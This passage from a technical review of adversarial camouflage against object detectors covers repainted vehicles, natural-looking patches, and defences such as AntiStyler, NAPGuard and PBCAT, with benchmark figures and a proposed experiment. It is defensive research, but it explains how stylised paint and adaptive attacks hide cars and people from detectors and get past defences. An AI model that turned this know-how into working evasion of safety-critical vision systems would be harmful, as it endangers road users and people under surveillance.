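In a further test on image files, Fang and colleagues took two scene-level vehicles for each of the five types of COCO scene and used Photoshop to place each one on five new backgrounds that varied in weather and season. AP50 for Faster R-CNN fell from 99.5% with ordinary vehicles to 38.2% with the repainted ones. This is evidence that the camouflage doesn't depend on one exact background. The test reveals little about how viewpoint or light affects it, because the vehicle's own pixels stayed the same in every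 scene.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which doesn't model geometry or material, cannot separate a vehicle's paint from the light that falls on it. Paint that reflects 60% of the light looks as bright in half shade as paint that reflects 30% does in full light. A painter who copied a dark area from the edited photograph might therefore paint a shadow onto the car, and it would stay there when the sun moved.

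A 3D model avoids this problem. In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) optimise a flat map of the car's surface, in which each point corresponds to one place on the body. During the search, their renderer varies the camera's distance and angle, the type and strength of the light, and how strongly the surface reflects it. Many earlier methods rendered the car first and then adjusted the brightness of the flat picture, which cannot reproduce the shadows that parts of the car cast on each other. The finished map can be printed as a set of stickers. An attacker could add a style loss to this search but would need an accurate 3D model of the car, whereas Fang and colleagues need only a photograph and a mask.

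## Defences that find and remove the altered region

An operator can defend a detector by cleaning each picture before it reaches the detector. The simplest way is to filter the whole picture, which may remove the adversarial pattern. Most defences made for object detectors instead look for the altered region and cover it, a strategy that *DisPatch* calls "detect and remove". Many of them leave the detector unchanged, so an operator can add them to an existing system.

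Nearly all published tests use patches that cover part of an object. Tests on stylised attacks are rare, and the only ones on repainted vehicles involve simple filters.

### Filtering the whole picture

Fang and colleagues applied two standard filters to their repainted COCO vehicles. Non-local means denoising replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels, near or far, whose surroundings look similar. Bilateral filtering averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces but keeps edges sharp. The table gives AP50 in percent, with the image-level result before the slash and the scene-level result after it.

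| Pictures | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Repainted, no filter | 15.0 / 16.6 | 19.2 / 12.5 |
| Repainted, denoised | 29.8 / 28.2 | 36.4 / 27.4 |
| Repainted, smoothed | 21.4 / 25.4 | 25.5 / 23.0 |

Denoising recovers 17% to 24% of the lost AP50, and smoothing recovers 9% to 13%. Fang and colleagues explain that their attack changes the vehicle's overall appearance and doesn't depend on fine noise. Suppose a car door has a brightness of 120. If the attacker adds noise that alternates between 8 levels above and 8 below, a filter that averages neighbouring pixels brings the door back to about 120. If the attacker repaints the whole door at a brightness of 70, the average is also about 70, so the filter doesn't undo the change.

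The filters help a little, so part of the adversarial pattern must be fine detail. Even a filter that removed the whole pattern would leave a car that looks like a hedge, and style alone cut Faster R-CNN's AP50 to 67.2 at the image level. Denoising recovers about 15 of the 52 points between that figure and the full attack. Fang and colleagues don't report how the filters affect the original photographs, or whether stronger settings would work better. A stronger filter would remove more of the pattern but also more of the detail the detector needs to recognise a car.

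### AntiStyler

In *AntiStyler*, Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues (2026) use style transfer as a defence. They found that the Gram matrices of adversarial patches have larger values than those of ordinary image regions. Stronger channel responses raise these values. If both channels in the earlier two-channel example responded twice as strongly, every value would quadruple, and the rows (6, 5) and (5, 6) would become (24, 20) and (20, 24).

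Random noise images also have large Gram matrices, so Yankelev and colleagues use noise to stand in for adversarial patches in general. Their defence therefore needs no training and no examples of attacks.

The first step adds a border of random pixels to the picture. According to a third-party summary of *AntiStyler*, the border gives the next step noise to act on even when the picture contains no patch, and leaving out the border cut Faster R-CNN's mean average precision on clean pictures from 51.6 to 38.8.

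Next, AntiStyler changes the picture slightly to lower

content loss − weight × style distance from random noise.

AntiStyler subtracts the style term that ordinary style transfer adds, which pushes the picture away from noise. It then marks the pixels that changed most.

The resulting mask has a dense cluster over the patch and stray specks elsewhere. AntiStyler cleans it up with a series of spatial filters. The first enlarges each marked spot so that neighbouring spots join, and the second shrinks the marked areas so that isolated specks vanish. Blurring the mask and applying a threshold closes small holes, and a final enlargement extends the mask over the patch's edges. AntiStyler then blanks out the masked area and passes the picture to the detector.

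Yankelev and colleagues tested AntiStyler on COCO images against three unstylised attacks. The Google patch is the original adversarial patch for classifiers, adapted to detectors. DPatch was designed for detectors. M-PGD confines a standard pixel-noise attack to a patch and removes the limit on its strength. The table gives mean average precision in percent, with the score without AntiStyler before the arrow and the score with it after.

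| Detector | Attack | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Google patch | 51.6 → 51.6 | 16.6 → 32.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | M-PGD | 45.8 → 45.8 | 22.3 → 38.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | DPatch | 49.4 → 48.9 | 23.0 → 38.3 |
| DETR | Google patch | 52.8 → 53.0 | 30.8 → 41.7 |
| DETR | M-PGD | 53.6 → 53.6 | 29.0 → 39.6 |
| DETR | DPatch | 56.8 → 57.8 | 35.5 → 44.4 |

On Faster R-CNN, AntiStyler recovers 45% to 67% of the precision lost to the patches, with almost no loss on clean pictures. A full recovery is unlikely because the blanked-out area still hides part of the object. Without the cleaning steps, the mask still provides most of the gain on attacked pictures, with a precision of 30.4 against the Google patch, but it lowers precision on clean pictures from 51.6 to 48.1. The cleaning steps therefore matter most for clean pictures.

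AntiStyler increases the time Faster R-CNN takes to process a picture from 43 to 93 milliseconds, which still allows about 11 pictures per second. In the same tests, two rival defences, DIFFender and PAD, took 7.6 and 55 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for a moving vehicle.

Yankelev and colleagues also tested the defences on photographs of real scenes containing physical patches, from the Superstore dataset. AntiStyler improved detection on the attacked photographs, while the other defences had no effect. All the defences, including AntiStyler, lowered precision on clean photographs.

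### Weaker results on natural-looking patches

In a second set of tests, Yankelev and colleagues placed patches on people in the INRIA photographs and ran seven detectors. T-SEA patches are unstylised and designed to transfer between detectors. AdvPatch is also unstylised, but its training includes a smoothness loss and a printability score. The natural-looking patches come from the NAP attack, which searches an image generator for pictures such as dogs. The table averages the published scores over the detectors and the patches of each type. Without AntiStyler, the detectors average 82.6 on clean photographs.

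| Patches | Without AntiStyler | With AntiStyler | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (2 patches) | 23.5 | 69.4 | 78% |
| AdvPatch (3 patches) | 35.7 | 59.8 | 51% |
| NAP (4 patches) | 42.2 | 49.4 | 18% |

AntiStyler recovers a much smaller share of the damage done by the natural-looking patches, so the fact that they do less damage to begin with doesn't explain the difference. The T-SEA figure is slightly inflated by SSD, which with AntiStyler scored 79.4 and 71.1 on people wearing T-SEA patches, well above its 57.7 on clean photographs. Yankelev and colleagues don't explain why. Without SSD, the share for T-SEA falls to 71%, while the other two barely change.

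In 6 of the 28 combinations of detector and natural-looking patch, AntiStyler made detection worse. DETR fell from 65.5 to 61.0 on one patch and from 46.5 to 41.6 on another. These drops are larger than the 1.8 points DETR lost when AntiStyler ran on clean photographs, probably because the mask missed much of the patch and covered part of the person instead. YOLO11 fell by 1.2 to 2.9 points on three patches, less than the 3.0 points it lost on clean photographs. SSD fell by 2.2 points on one patch.

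AntiStyler needs no training, but Yankelev and colleagues chose its settings for these photographs using separate pictures that contained one AdvPatch and two of the four NAP patches. This gave the defence some help against these attacks. One of the two NAP patches left out of the tuning gave the weakest result, an average gain of 1.5 points.

### Why a style loss may weaken the signal

The NAP patches come from an image generator, so these results don't directly measure how well AntiStyler handles stylised attacks. It may well have similar difficulty with them. AntiStyler flags unusually large Gram matrices, while the style losses of Duan and colleagues and Ji and colleagues pull the altered region's Gram matrices towards those of a natural texture or the background. The region should stand out less as the match gets closer. This is an inference, as no published test seems to have run AntiStyler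 on patches made with a Gram-matrix style loss.

The mathematics of the style loss supports it. At a single layer, the style term pushes the features at position *k* by an amount proportional to

(*G* − *N*) *f*ₖ,

where *G* is the Gram matrix of the whole picture, *N* is that of the noise, and *f*ₖ lists the channel responses at that position. The first factor is the same everywhere, so the push varies only with the local responses. Squaring the pushes and adding them up over a region gives a total that depends on the region only through its own Gram matrix. If a rusty patch had exactly the same Gram matrix as an equal area of real rust, both would receive the same total push.

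In practice the match is never exact, because the adversarial loss pulls the patch away from the reference texture. AntiStyler also measures changes in pixels, and the network passes changes in features back to pixels unevenly. An attack that trades much of its camouflage for strength could therefore still stand out.

Yankelev and colleagues came closest to testing this inference when they ran AntiStyler on patches that blend into the background. It raised precision from 30.3 to 36.5, a gain of 6.2 points, compared with 15.6 points for square patches. The smaller gain fits the inference, but precision rose by only 7.9 points for circular patches, so blending may not be the main reason. Yankelev and colleagues also don't explain how they made the patches blend in.

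Natural textures can also cause false alarms. On clean pictures, AntiStyler sometimes masked vegetation and brightly patterned fabrics. Both a hedge and a car painted to match it might therefore trigger the defence.

### NAPGuard

In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a separate network to find natural-looking patches. They convert YOLOv5 into a detector with a single class, "patch", and train it on a dataset they built, which contains 9,266 pictures with 25 different patches, 15 of which look natural.

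One defence is based on the premise that the adversarial part of a patch lies mostly in its fine detail (its high frequencies). On this view, natural-looking patches are hard to find because their fine detail resembles that of their surroundings. Training therefore includes a sharpened copy of each picture, in which the surroundings also have strong fine detail.

To sharpen a picture, they subtract its Laplacian, which measures how each pixel differs from its neighbours. In a common version with four neighbours, a pixel of brightness 120 surrounded by pixels of 110 has a Laplacian of 4 × 110 − 4 × 120 = −40. Subtracting this gives 160, so a difference of 10 levels becomes a difference of 50. The training loss is

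0.6 × patch-finding loss on the original + 0.4 × patch-finding loss on the sharpened copy + 10 × distance between their features.

The last term makes the network produce similar features for both versions. This should make it less likely to detect patches merely because they are sharper than their surroundings.

When NAPGuard runs on a new picture, it also blurs areas with strong coarse detail to make the fine detail of a patch stand out more. This step adds only about 0.1 points on natural-looking patches, so almost all of the improvement comes from the training.

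NAPGuard finds natural-looking patches with an average precision of 91.0%, compared with 52.9% for the same network without the extra training terms and the blurring. Precision improves most, from 36.2% to 86.1%, for LAP, the cartoon-like patch that Yan and colleagues use as their example of a fixed art style. SAC, an earlier defence that uses a segmentation network, scores zero on all three types of natural-looking patch.

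These scores measure how accurately NAPGuard draws boxes around patches, not how many hidden people the detector finds once the defence has covered the patch. In the COCO tests by Yankelev and colleagues, which measure recovery, NAPGuard beat AntiStyler on DETR under M-PGD (41.8 against 39.6) and DPatch (46.0 against 44.4). But it took about four times as long per picture and scored 1 to 3 points lower on clean pictures.

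### A benchmark of 11 defences

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 pictures. Nearly all the patches hide people. The table gives AP50 for people, in percent and averaged over the detectors, for six of the defences.

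| Defence | How it finds a patch | Attacked | Clean | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | 92.7 | – |
| NutNet | Looks for areas that a network trained on clean pictures cannot reproduce | 76.5 | 89.4 | 0.07 |
| PAD | Splits the picture into segments and looks for ones that don't fit their surroundings | 76.1 | 91.4 | 32 |
| NAPGuard | Uses a detector trained on patches | 75.9 | 92.7 | 0.46 |
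| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6 | 86.6 | 0.83 |
| SAC | Uses a segmentation network trained on patches | 60.9 | 92.7 | 0.04 |
| DIFFender | Uses a diffusion model guided by text | 56.2 | 86.6 | 12 |

NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet restored the most detections of people. Accuracy at finding patches is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a defence works. How a defence fills the region matters less. Zheng and colleagues found only modest differences between black, grey and a reconstruction of the missing background, with black slightly better than grey.

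They also took 540 photographs of 30 printed patches, varying the distance, angle and lighting. Defences that did well on image files generally did well on these photographs too. PAD was an exception because it often mistook people for patches and covered them.

#### Natural-looking patches in the benchmark

The benchmark includes two natural-looking attacks, NAP and DM-NAP. DM-NAP uses a diffusion model instead of NAP's generator. TC-EGA is an unstylised attack that produces a repeating texture for clothes. The table gives AP50 in percent before and after four of the defences.

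| Attack | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 58.8 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 |
| NAP | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

PAD handles natural-looking patches about as well as other patches, judged by the share of lost precision it recovers. Measured roughly against the clean average of 92.7, it recovers 50% of the loss from NAP and 62% of the loss from DM-NAP, compared with 59% to 66% for the other three attacks. Zheng and colleagues conclude that most defences bring only slight improvements against natural-looking patches. The gains are small in points because these patches are weak attacks, which leave less precision to recover.

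NAPGuard recovers 76% of the loss caused by T-SEA, but only 40% for NAP and 13% for DM-NAP. SAC recovers almost none of the loss from NAP or DM-NAP. Both defences were trained on example patches, while PAD needs no such training, which suggests that they do poorly mainly because the patches differ from their training examples. NutNet, which was trained only on clean images, falls in between, recovering 37% for NAP and 47% for DM-NAP.

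Of the attacks in the benchmark, LAP is the closest to a stylised one. On images with LAP patches, AP50 was 85.3 with PAD, 83.4 with NutNet, 77.4 with NAPGuard and 54.2 with SAC. Zheng and colleagues give no figure for LAP without a defence, so how much AP50 each defence recovered is unknown.

### Frequencies or data distribution

Zheng and colleagues dispute Wu and colleagues' explanation of why natural-looking patches are hard to find. They plotted the frequencies in five kinds of patch and found little difference in fine detail between the natural-looking ones and the rest. They instead attribute the difficulty to differences in data distribution, the overall statistics of the patches.

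Their evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of a network's features for two sets of pictures. A lower value means the sets are more similar. For patches built on Faster R-CNN, the three unnatural kinds differ from one another by 57 to 75, while the two natural-looking kinds differ from them by 149 to 173. Training a defence on unnatural patches therefore gives it no examples much like the natural-looking ones.

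In the same figures, the patches that look natural to people are further from clean pictures (156 and 159) than the unnatural ones are (91 to 127). This may be because a close-up of a dog on someone's chest differs in subject from a street scene. If so, a defence that looks for departures from clean pictures still has a difference to detect, which fits the better results of PAD and NutNet.

One exception supports the explanation more strongly than the main results do, because it shows that an unusual patch can evade a trained defence without looking natural. TC-EGA's patches look unnatural, but those built on YOLOv2 differ from every other kind by a distance of at least 142. They also get past NAPGuard. With that defence in place, YOLOv2's AP50 is 47.5 under TC-EGA, compared with 72.9 under T-SEA and 55.9 under DM-NAP.

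The case against high frequencies is less certain. Wu and colleagues plotted the same kind of data and drew the opposite conclusion, and neither team reports a numerical test. Training with sharpened pictures also clearly helped NAPGuard find natural-looking patches, though perhaps not for the reason Wu and colleagues give.

Zheng and colleagues then retrained three defences on part of their own dataset. With NAPGuard, AP50 rose from 71.4 to 85.7 under DM-NAP and from 79.0 to 85.4 under NAP. But the training data contained patches from both attacks, so the gains don't show that NAPGuard can handle a new kind of natural-looking patch. The two attacks they kept out of the training data, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, both produce unnatural patches. Under AdvCloak, AP50 rose from 4.2 to 71.3 with SAC and from 52.2 to 73.2 with NAPGuard, but only from 18.3 to 22.4 with Ad-YOLO, which adds a "patch"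 class to a YOLO detector.

The distribution account implies that a defence trained on dogs and cartoons may not work against attacks styled as rust or dead leaves. This would favour the attacker, who can choose a new reference picture for every attack, while the defender has to collect examples in advance. Nobody seems to have tested whether such defences fail on new styles.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports higher scores on natural-looking patches. Its defence splits the picture into frequencies and also uses adversarial training. With this defence, Faster R-CNN keeps an AP50 of at least 89.6% against every NAP patch tested. Adversarial training changes the detector itself, so the figure doesn't show how much the decomposition contributes. The experiment also used ready-made patches, which the attackers had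 not optimised against this defence.

### Patches that create false detections

Zheng and colleagues also tested a patch that makes YOLOv2 detect people who aren't there. They placed it in photographs without people, so a lower score means a better defence. The patch scored 35.4 on YOLOv2 without a defence, 1.0 with NAPGuard, and zero with PAD and NutNet. PAD and NutNet also brought the score to zero on five other detectors. Covering the patch works well here because there is no real object behind it.

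Some defences made matters worse. On SSD, DIFFender raised the score from 3.0 to 12.6, and another defence, Zmask, raised it to 12.0. These results come from a single unstylised patch, so they provide little evidence about false detections caused by something like oil stains, which a defence would first have to distinguish from ordinary road surface.

### Adaptive attacks

Most of the results so far come from attackers who ignored the defence. An adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account during the search, is a better guide to how long the defence will remain useful once attackers know about it.

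According to the third-party summary of *AntiStyler*, the defence still improved mean average precision by about 5 to 7 points under adaptive attacks. Against the ordinary version of the same attack, M-PGD, it gained 15.7 points on Faster R-CNN. AntiStyler seems to lose more than half of its benefit when the attack is adaptive, although the summary doesn't give the figures for each attack.

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against the defences in their benchmark but published the results only as a graph. They conclude that such attacks can largely bypass existing defences. PAD was largely unaffected, while SAC was easy to bypass. DIFFender resisted adaptive attacks better than NutNet, even though NutNet was far stronger against ordinary attacks. A ranking based on ordinary attacks can therefore mislead an operator who expects attackers to adapt to the defence. The main *NAPGuard*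 paper contains no adaptive test.

None of these adaptive tests included a style loss. Adding one might make the attack harder, because the pattern would have to fool the detector, evade the defence and still look like rust. But it might make evasion easier if the defence relies on detecting unnatural texture, since the style loss removes some of that texture.

### When the altered region is the whole object

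Masking a patch works because the rest of the object stays visible. If a rust patch covers 13.5% of a car, the detector can still see most of the car after the patch is masked. Fang and colleagues repaint every visible part of the vehicle, so a perfect mask would cover the entire car, and the detector would have to recognise it from a blank silhouette and its surroundings.

The published tests don't show how often it could. Fang and colleagues tried only the two filters, and Zheng and colleagues leave attacks printed on clothes and cars to future work. A defence might do better by replacing the rust with ordinary paint, but it would first have to recognise the rusty area as a car.

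Certified defences have a mathematical guarantee against patches, but only up to an assumed number and size. If the assumed size leaves any part of a car uncovered, the guarantee would not apply to a car repainted all over. With ObjectSeeker, a certified defence, YOLOv3 had an AP50 of 69.2 against a single T-SEA patch per person, compared with 87.4 with NutNet, which has no guarantee.

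## Defences that train the detector

The operator can train the detector on attacked pictures, or on pictures in many styles, to find the car under its new paint. This requires access to the detector's weights and a lot of computing, but nobody has to locate the altered region or clean each picture.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's weights to lower its loss on labelled photographs. Adversarial training adds an attack to that process:

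minimise over the weights: average over photographs of [highest loss that any allowed change can cause]

At each step, the training program alters a picture to attack the current detector, then adjusts the weights so that the detector does better on the altered picture. Finding the exact change that maximises the loss would take too long, so the program uses the worst change it can find in a few gradient steps.

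The detector learns to withstand only the kinds of change that the training attack is allowed to make. A common limit for detectors is a change of 4 brightness levels per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. Under that limit, a car door with a brightness of 120 stays between 116 and 124 throughout training. If an attacker repaints the door at a brightness of 70, the change is far outside that range, and the training does not guarantee that the detector will still detect the car.

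Training on faint noise can still help against larger changes, but it helps much less when the attack is designed for the trained detector. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences against shirts and trousers covered in an adversarial texture, which did not have to look natural. A texture built on an undefended Faster R-CNN cut that detector's average precision for people to 0.03%, while a Faster R-CNN trained on 4-level noise kept 62.7%. A new texture built against the noise-trained detector cut its average precision to 6.0%.

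They also printed the textures on cloth and filmed two people turning in circles. The first set of clothes defeated the noise-trained detector in 5.5% of frames, and the second set defeated it in 76.6%. Masking did badly even without an adaptive attack. SAC and NAPGuard both left precision below 0.5% on the texture built for the undefended detector.

### PBCAT

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) widens the attack used in training by combining small, visible patches with faint noise over the whole picture.

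During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The program places the patch at random near the middle of the object's box, because a fixed position would reveal where the box should go. It divides the patch into an 8-by-8 grid and keeps the 32 cells where the loss has the largest gradients. For an object with a square box, these cells cover 8% of the box. The attack can change pixels in these cells by up to 64 brightness levels, and it adds noise of up to 4 levels elsewhere. It could therefore darken parts of the door from 120 to 70, but not the whole door.

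To save time, the program uses each gradient calculation twice, once to update the detector and once to update the attack. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for noise alone.

Li and colleagues trained on COCO and tested mainly on people, using attacks that took each defence into account. AdvPatch is a square patch, AdvTexture is a repeating pattern for clothes, and AdvCaT resembles ordinary camouflage clothing. Jedi, a rival defence, masks areas where the pixel values are unusually unpredictable. The table gives AP50 for people in percent. The two clothing attacks use rendered images of people, which have a separate clean score.

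| Faster R-CNN with | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean renderings | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 81.1 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowers the detector's score by 0.8 points on clean photographs of people and raises it by 6.1 on clean renderings. Li and colleagues don't report a score on clean images for all 80 COCO classes, which would matter more to someone who needs to detect cars.

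The results against clothing are the most relevant to a repainted car, because the pattern covers most of the object and PBCAT never trained on such patterns. AdvCaT must also look like something ordinary, though it has no style loss. But Zhang and colleagues' unrestricted texture left a noise-trained detector with only 6.0%, compared with 30.5% and 39.6% here. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different picture sizes, but PBCAT might also do much worse against a less restricted texture.

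The gains also vary between detectors. With PBCAT, the one-stage detector FCOS kept 55.1% against AdvTexture but only 26.0% against AdvCaT, while DN-DETR, a descendant of DETR, kept 16.8% against AdvTexture and 56.8% against AdvCaT. Against AdvPatch, PBCAT raised FCOS only from 53.9% with no defence to 58.0%.

#### What the training attack contributes

Training Faster R-CNN on square patches alone gave 35.4% against AdvPatch and less than 2% against either clothing attack, about the same as with no defence. Adding noise raised the results to 72.8% for AdvPatch, 24.9% for AdvTexture and 19.5% for AdvCaT. Both clothing results are still lower than with noise alone, so PBCAT's advantage against clothing attacks depends on choosing the cells by gradient.

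Larger patches made the defence worse. In a version with 16 cells, doubling the patch's width and height cut AP50 from 78.3% to 63.4% against AdvPatch and from 50.8% to 24.6% against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues suspect that large, unrestricted patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from. If so, training on stylised attacks might work better, because a content loss would keep the car's shape while the paint changed, but nobody seems to have tried this on a detector.

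PBCAT has had one test on natural-looking patches. NAP patches built on the undefended Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's AP50 to 54.4%, while the Faster R-CNN trained with PBCAT scored 86.3%. The attack was not adaptive, and Zhang and colleagues' results show how much difference an adaptive attack can make.

### Mixtures of noise attacks

Winter and colleagues compared training sets instead of designing a new training attack. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on pictures they had attacked in advance, so the attack did not adapt as the detector improved. The table gives mean average precision in percent for four of the training sets. The strong version of EBAD changes pixels by up to 50 levels and visibly distorts the picture.

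| Training pictures | Clean | OSFD (any error) | Strong EBAD (wrong labels) | PhantomSponges (false detections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 63.9 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 65.4 |
| Strong EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% strong EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 67.4 |

The mixture in the last row was the most robust. It kept nearly all of the protection that training on each attack alone gave against that attack, and lowered the score on clean pictures by 2.8 points. Adding clean pictures to a training set generally improved accuracy only slightly and greatly reduced protection. When training used another attack, CAA, cutting the share of attacked pictures from 100% to 25% raised the score on clean pictures by about 2 points but lowered the score against OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0.

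Winter and colleagues conclude that training on weak attacks does not protect against strong ones. A stronger attack need not change pixels more. OSFD changes pixels by at most about 7 levels and the mildest version of EBAD by up to 10, yet the detector trained on OSFD scored 73.6 against mild EBAD, while the one trained on mild EBAD scored only 36.9 against OSFD. OSFD distorts the detector's internal features, which may make it more useful for training than attacks aimed at the label.

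The scores probably overstate the protection. The mixture scored slightly higher under a mild version of CAA (73.7) than on clean pictures (73.0), which suggests that the test reused pictures built to fool the original detector. The benchmark also has no attack designed purely to hide objects, so its best mixture is untested against attacks like the rusty car.

### Style losses in the training attack

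Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*, put style transfer's losses into adversarial training, but for image classifiers. For each training picture, such as a ship, the program picks a random picture from another class, such as a dog. It then changes the ship to lower

style loss + content loss + cross-entropy loss for "dog",

with a weight on each term. The style loss compares Gram matrices. The content loss pulls the ship's features towards the dog's instead of preserving the ship's own. A further loss then trains the classifier to keep the altered ship's features close to those of the original ship and far from the dog's.

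On CIFAR-10, their classifier labelled 93.3% of clean pictures correctly and 78.5% under a 100-step noise attack. Standard adversarial training scored 85.7% on clean pictures and 44.8% under attack. Of the three losses used alone, style protected the classifier least and cross-entropy most. Style and content together beat cross-entropy alone, and all three together did best.

Despite the name, the training pictures don't look restyled, because no pixel may change by more than 8 levels. Changes that small can shift the Gram matrix slightly but can't make a clean door look rusty. The classifier also remained vulnerable to large local changes. Its accuracy fell to 23.1% when an attacker could place an 11-by-11-pixel adversarial square, covering 12% of the area, anywhere on the 32-by-32-pixel pictures. This was better than the 3.0% for standard adversarial training, but it suggests that the defence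 may not work well against repainting.

### Training on restyled pictures

Style augmentation changes the training pictures visibly but doesn't search for the worst change. Jackson and colleagues used a network that redraws a picture in a style described by 100 numbers. They drew the numbers at random from a distribution fitted to a large collection of paintings, so each training picture could appear in a new style without anyone choosing a painting. A strength setting controls how much of the random style is blended with the picture's own.

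The training goal is therefore an average over random styles:

minimise over the weights: average over photographs and random styles of [loss]

A detector trained this way may detect cars with most kinds of rust but still miss one when an attacker arranges the rust to fool it.

Jackson and colleagues tested classifiers and a depth-estimation network but did not attack them. In one test, they trained a classifier on shop and webcam pictures of office objects, then tested it on photographs from a better camera. Its accuracy was 78.9% with no augmentation, 88.2% with random styles, 89.0% with ordinary augmentation such as flips and crops, and 95.2% with both.

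Which part of a detector is trained on restyled pictures seems to matter. After a feature extractor trained on stylised ImageNet brought no significant gain, Kadish and colleagues restyled 58,672 COCO photographs of people as paintings and fine-tuned the detector itself on them. This version reached an AP50 of 68% on artworks, compared with 58% for the best earlier results.

Restyling may not account for all 10 points, because the earlier results came from other detectors and training sets. Kadish and colleagues did not fine-tune the same detector on the original photographs in either of their two main experiments. They also restyled whole pictures, so a person and the wall behind them changed together. A stylised attack changes only the target object, for example by making a car look like a hedge while the rest of the street stays the same.

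Newer work comes closer to that situation but does not test attacked detectors. *Texture-Aware Strategies for Subregion Style Transfer Augmentation* (2026) restyles parts of a picture and reports better accuracy and robustness for classifiers on a set of small photographs. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) restyles computer-generated training pictures. Its classifier reached 93.5% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 degraded by noise, blur and similar faults.

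*Style-Aligned Image Composition for Robust Detection of Abnormal Cells in Cytopathology* (2025) adds 5,696 synthetic microscope images with matched staining styles to the detectors' training set. This improved YOLOv8's accuracy by 3.1 points and Faster R-CNN's by 2.5, but the detectors were not tested against adversarial attacks.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested adversarial training or style augmentation against a style-loss attack on a detector. *StyleFool* (2022), which presents a style-transfer attack on video classifiers, argues that adversarial training would help little because the attacker can always choose another style. This is plausible, but the paper reports no measurements to support it.

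Faster R-CNN is the natural detector for a first test, since both PBCAT and Fang and colleagues' attack have results on it. ViTDet would be a useful second. The experiment needs four versions of each detector, all with the same starting weights and the same amount of extra training:

- one trained on ordinary photographs
- one trained on photographs with randomly restyled vehicles
- one trained with PBCAT
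- one trained on vehicles repainted by the stylised attack itself

Fine-tuning the detector on clean pictures alone is an essential control. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, this raised YOLOv3's score against mild EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7, because the new pictures resembled the test set.

Training on the stylised attack would be the slowest part. At 7 to 8 seconds per image, repainting Fang and colleagues' 8,965 COCO training images once would take 17 to 20 hours. A practical compromise would be to train the attack, repaint the images, fine-tune the detector on them, and repeat a few times.

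The experimenter should test each finished detector by retraining the attack against it, using styles that no detector saw in training. If the training styles were water and trees, the test could use rust and sand, which would check *StyleFool*'s argument directly. Also running the attack without its adversarial loss would show whether a defence works against the unfamiliar paint, the optimised pattern or both.

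Clean accuracy needs its own column, both as AP50 and as COCO's stricter average. The errors need separate counts:

| Error | What to count |
|---|---|
| Miss | Real vehicles with no "vehicle" box at an IoU of 0.1 or more |
| Shifted box | Real vehicles whose best "vehicle" box has an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| False detection | "Vehicle" boxes with an IoU below 0.1 against every real vehicle, per picture |

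The experimenter should also record how far each remaining box moved, to catch smaller shifts. Training can lower a detector's confidence in everything. Choosing each detector's confidence threshold so that all of them produce the same number of false detections on clean photographs would keep the counts comparable.

A hiding attack would mostly test for misses. A fair test for false detections and misplaced boxes needs attacks designed to cause them. These would use the same style loss, but with an adversarial loss that creates boxes on restyled tarmac or moves the box on a real car. With 400 vehicles, a miss rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, so Fang and colleagues' 400 COCO test images would be enough to detect a large benefit but not to rank defences that perform similarly.
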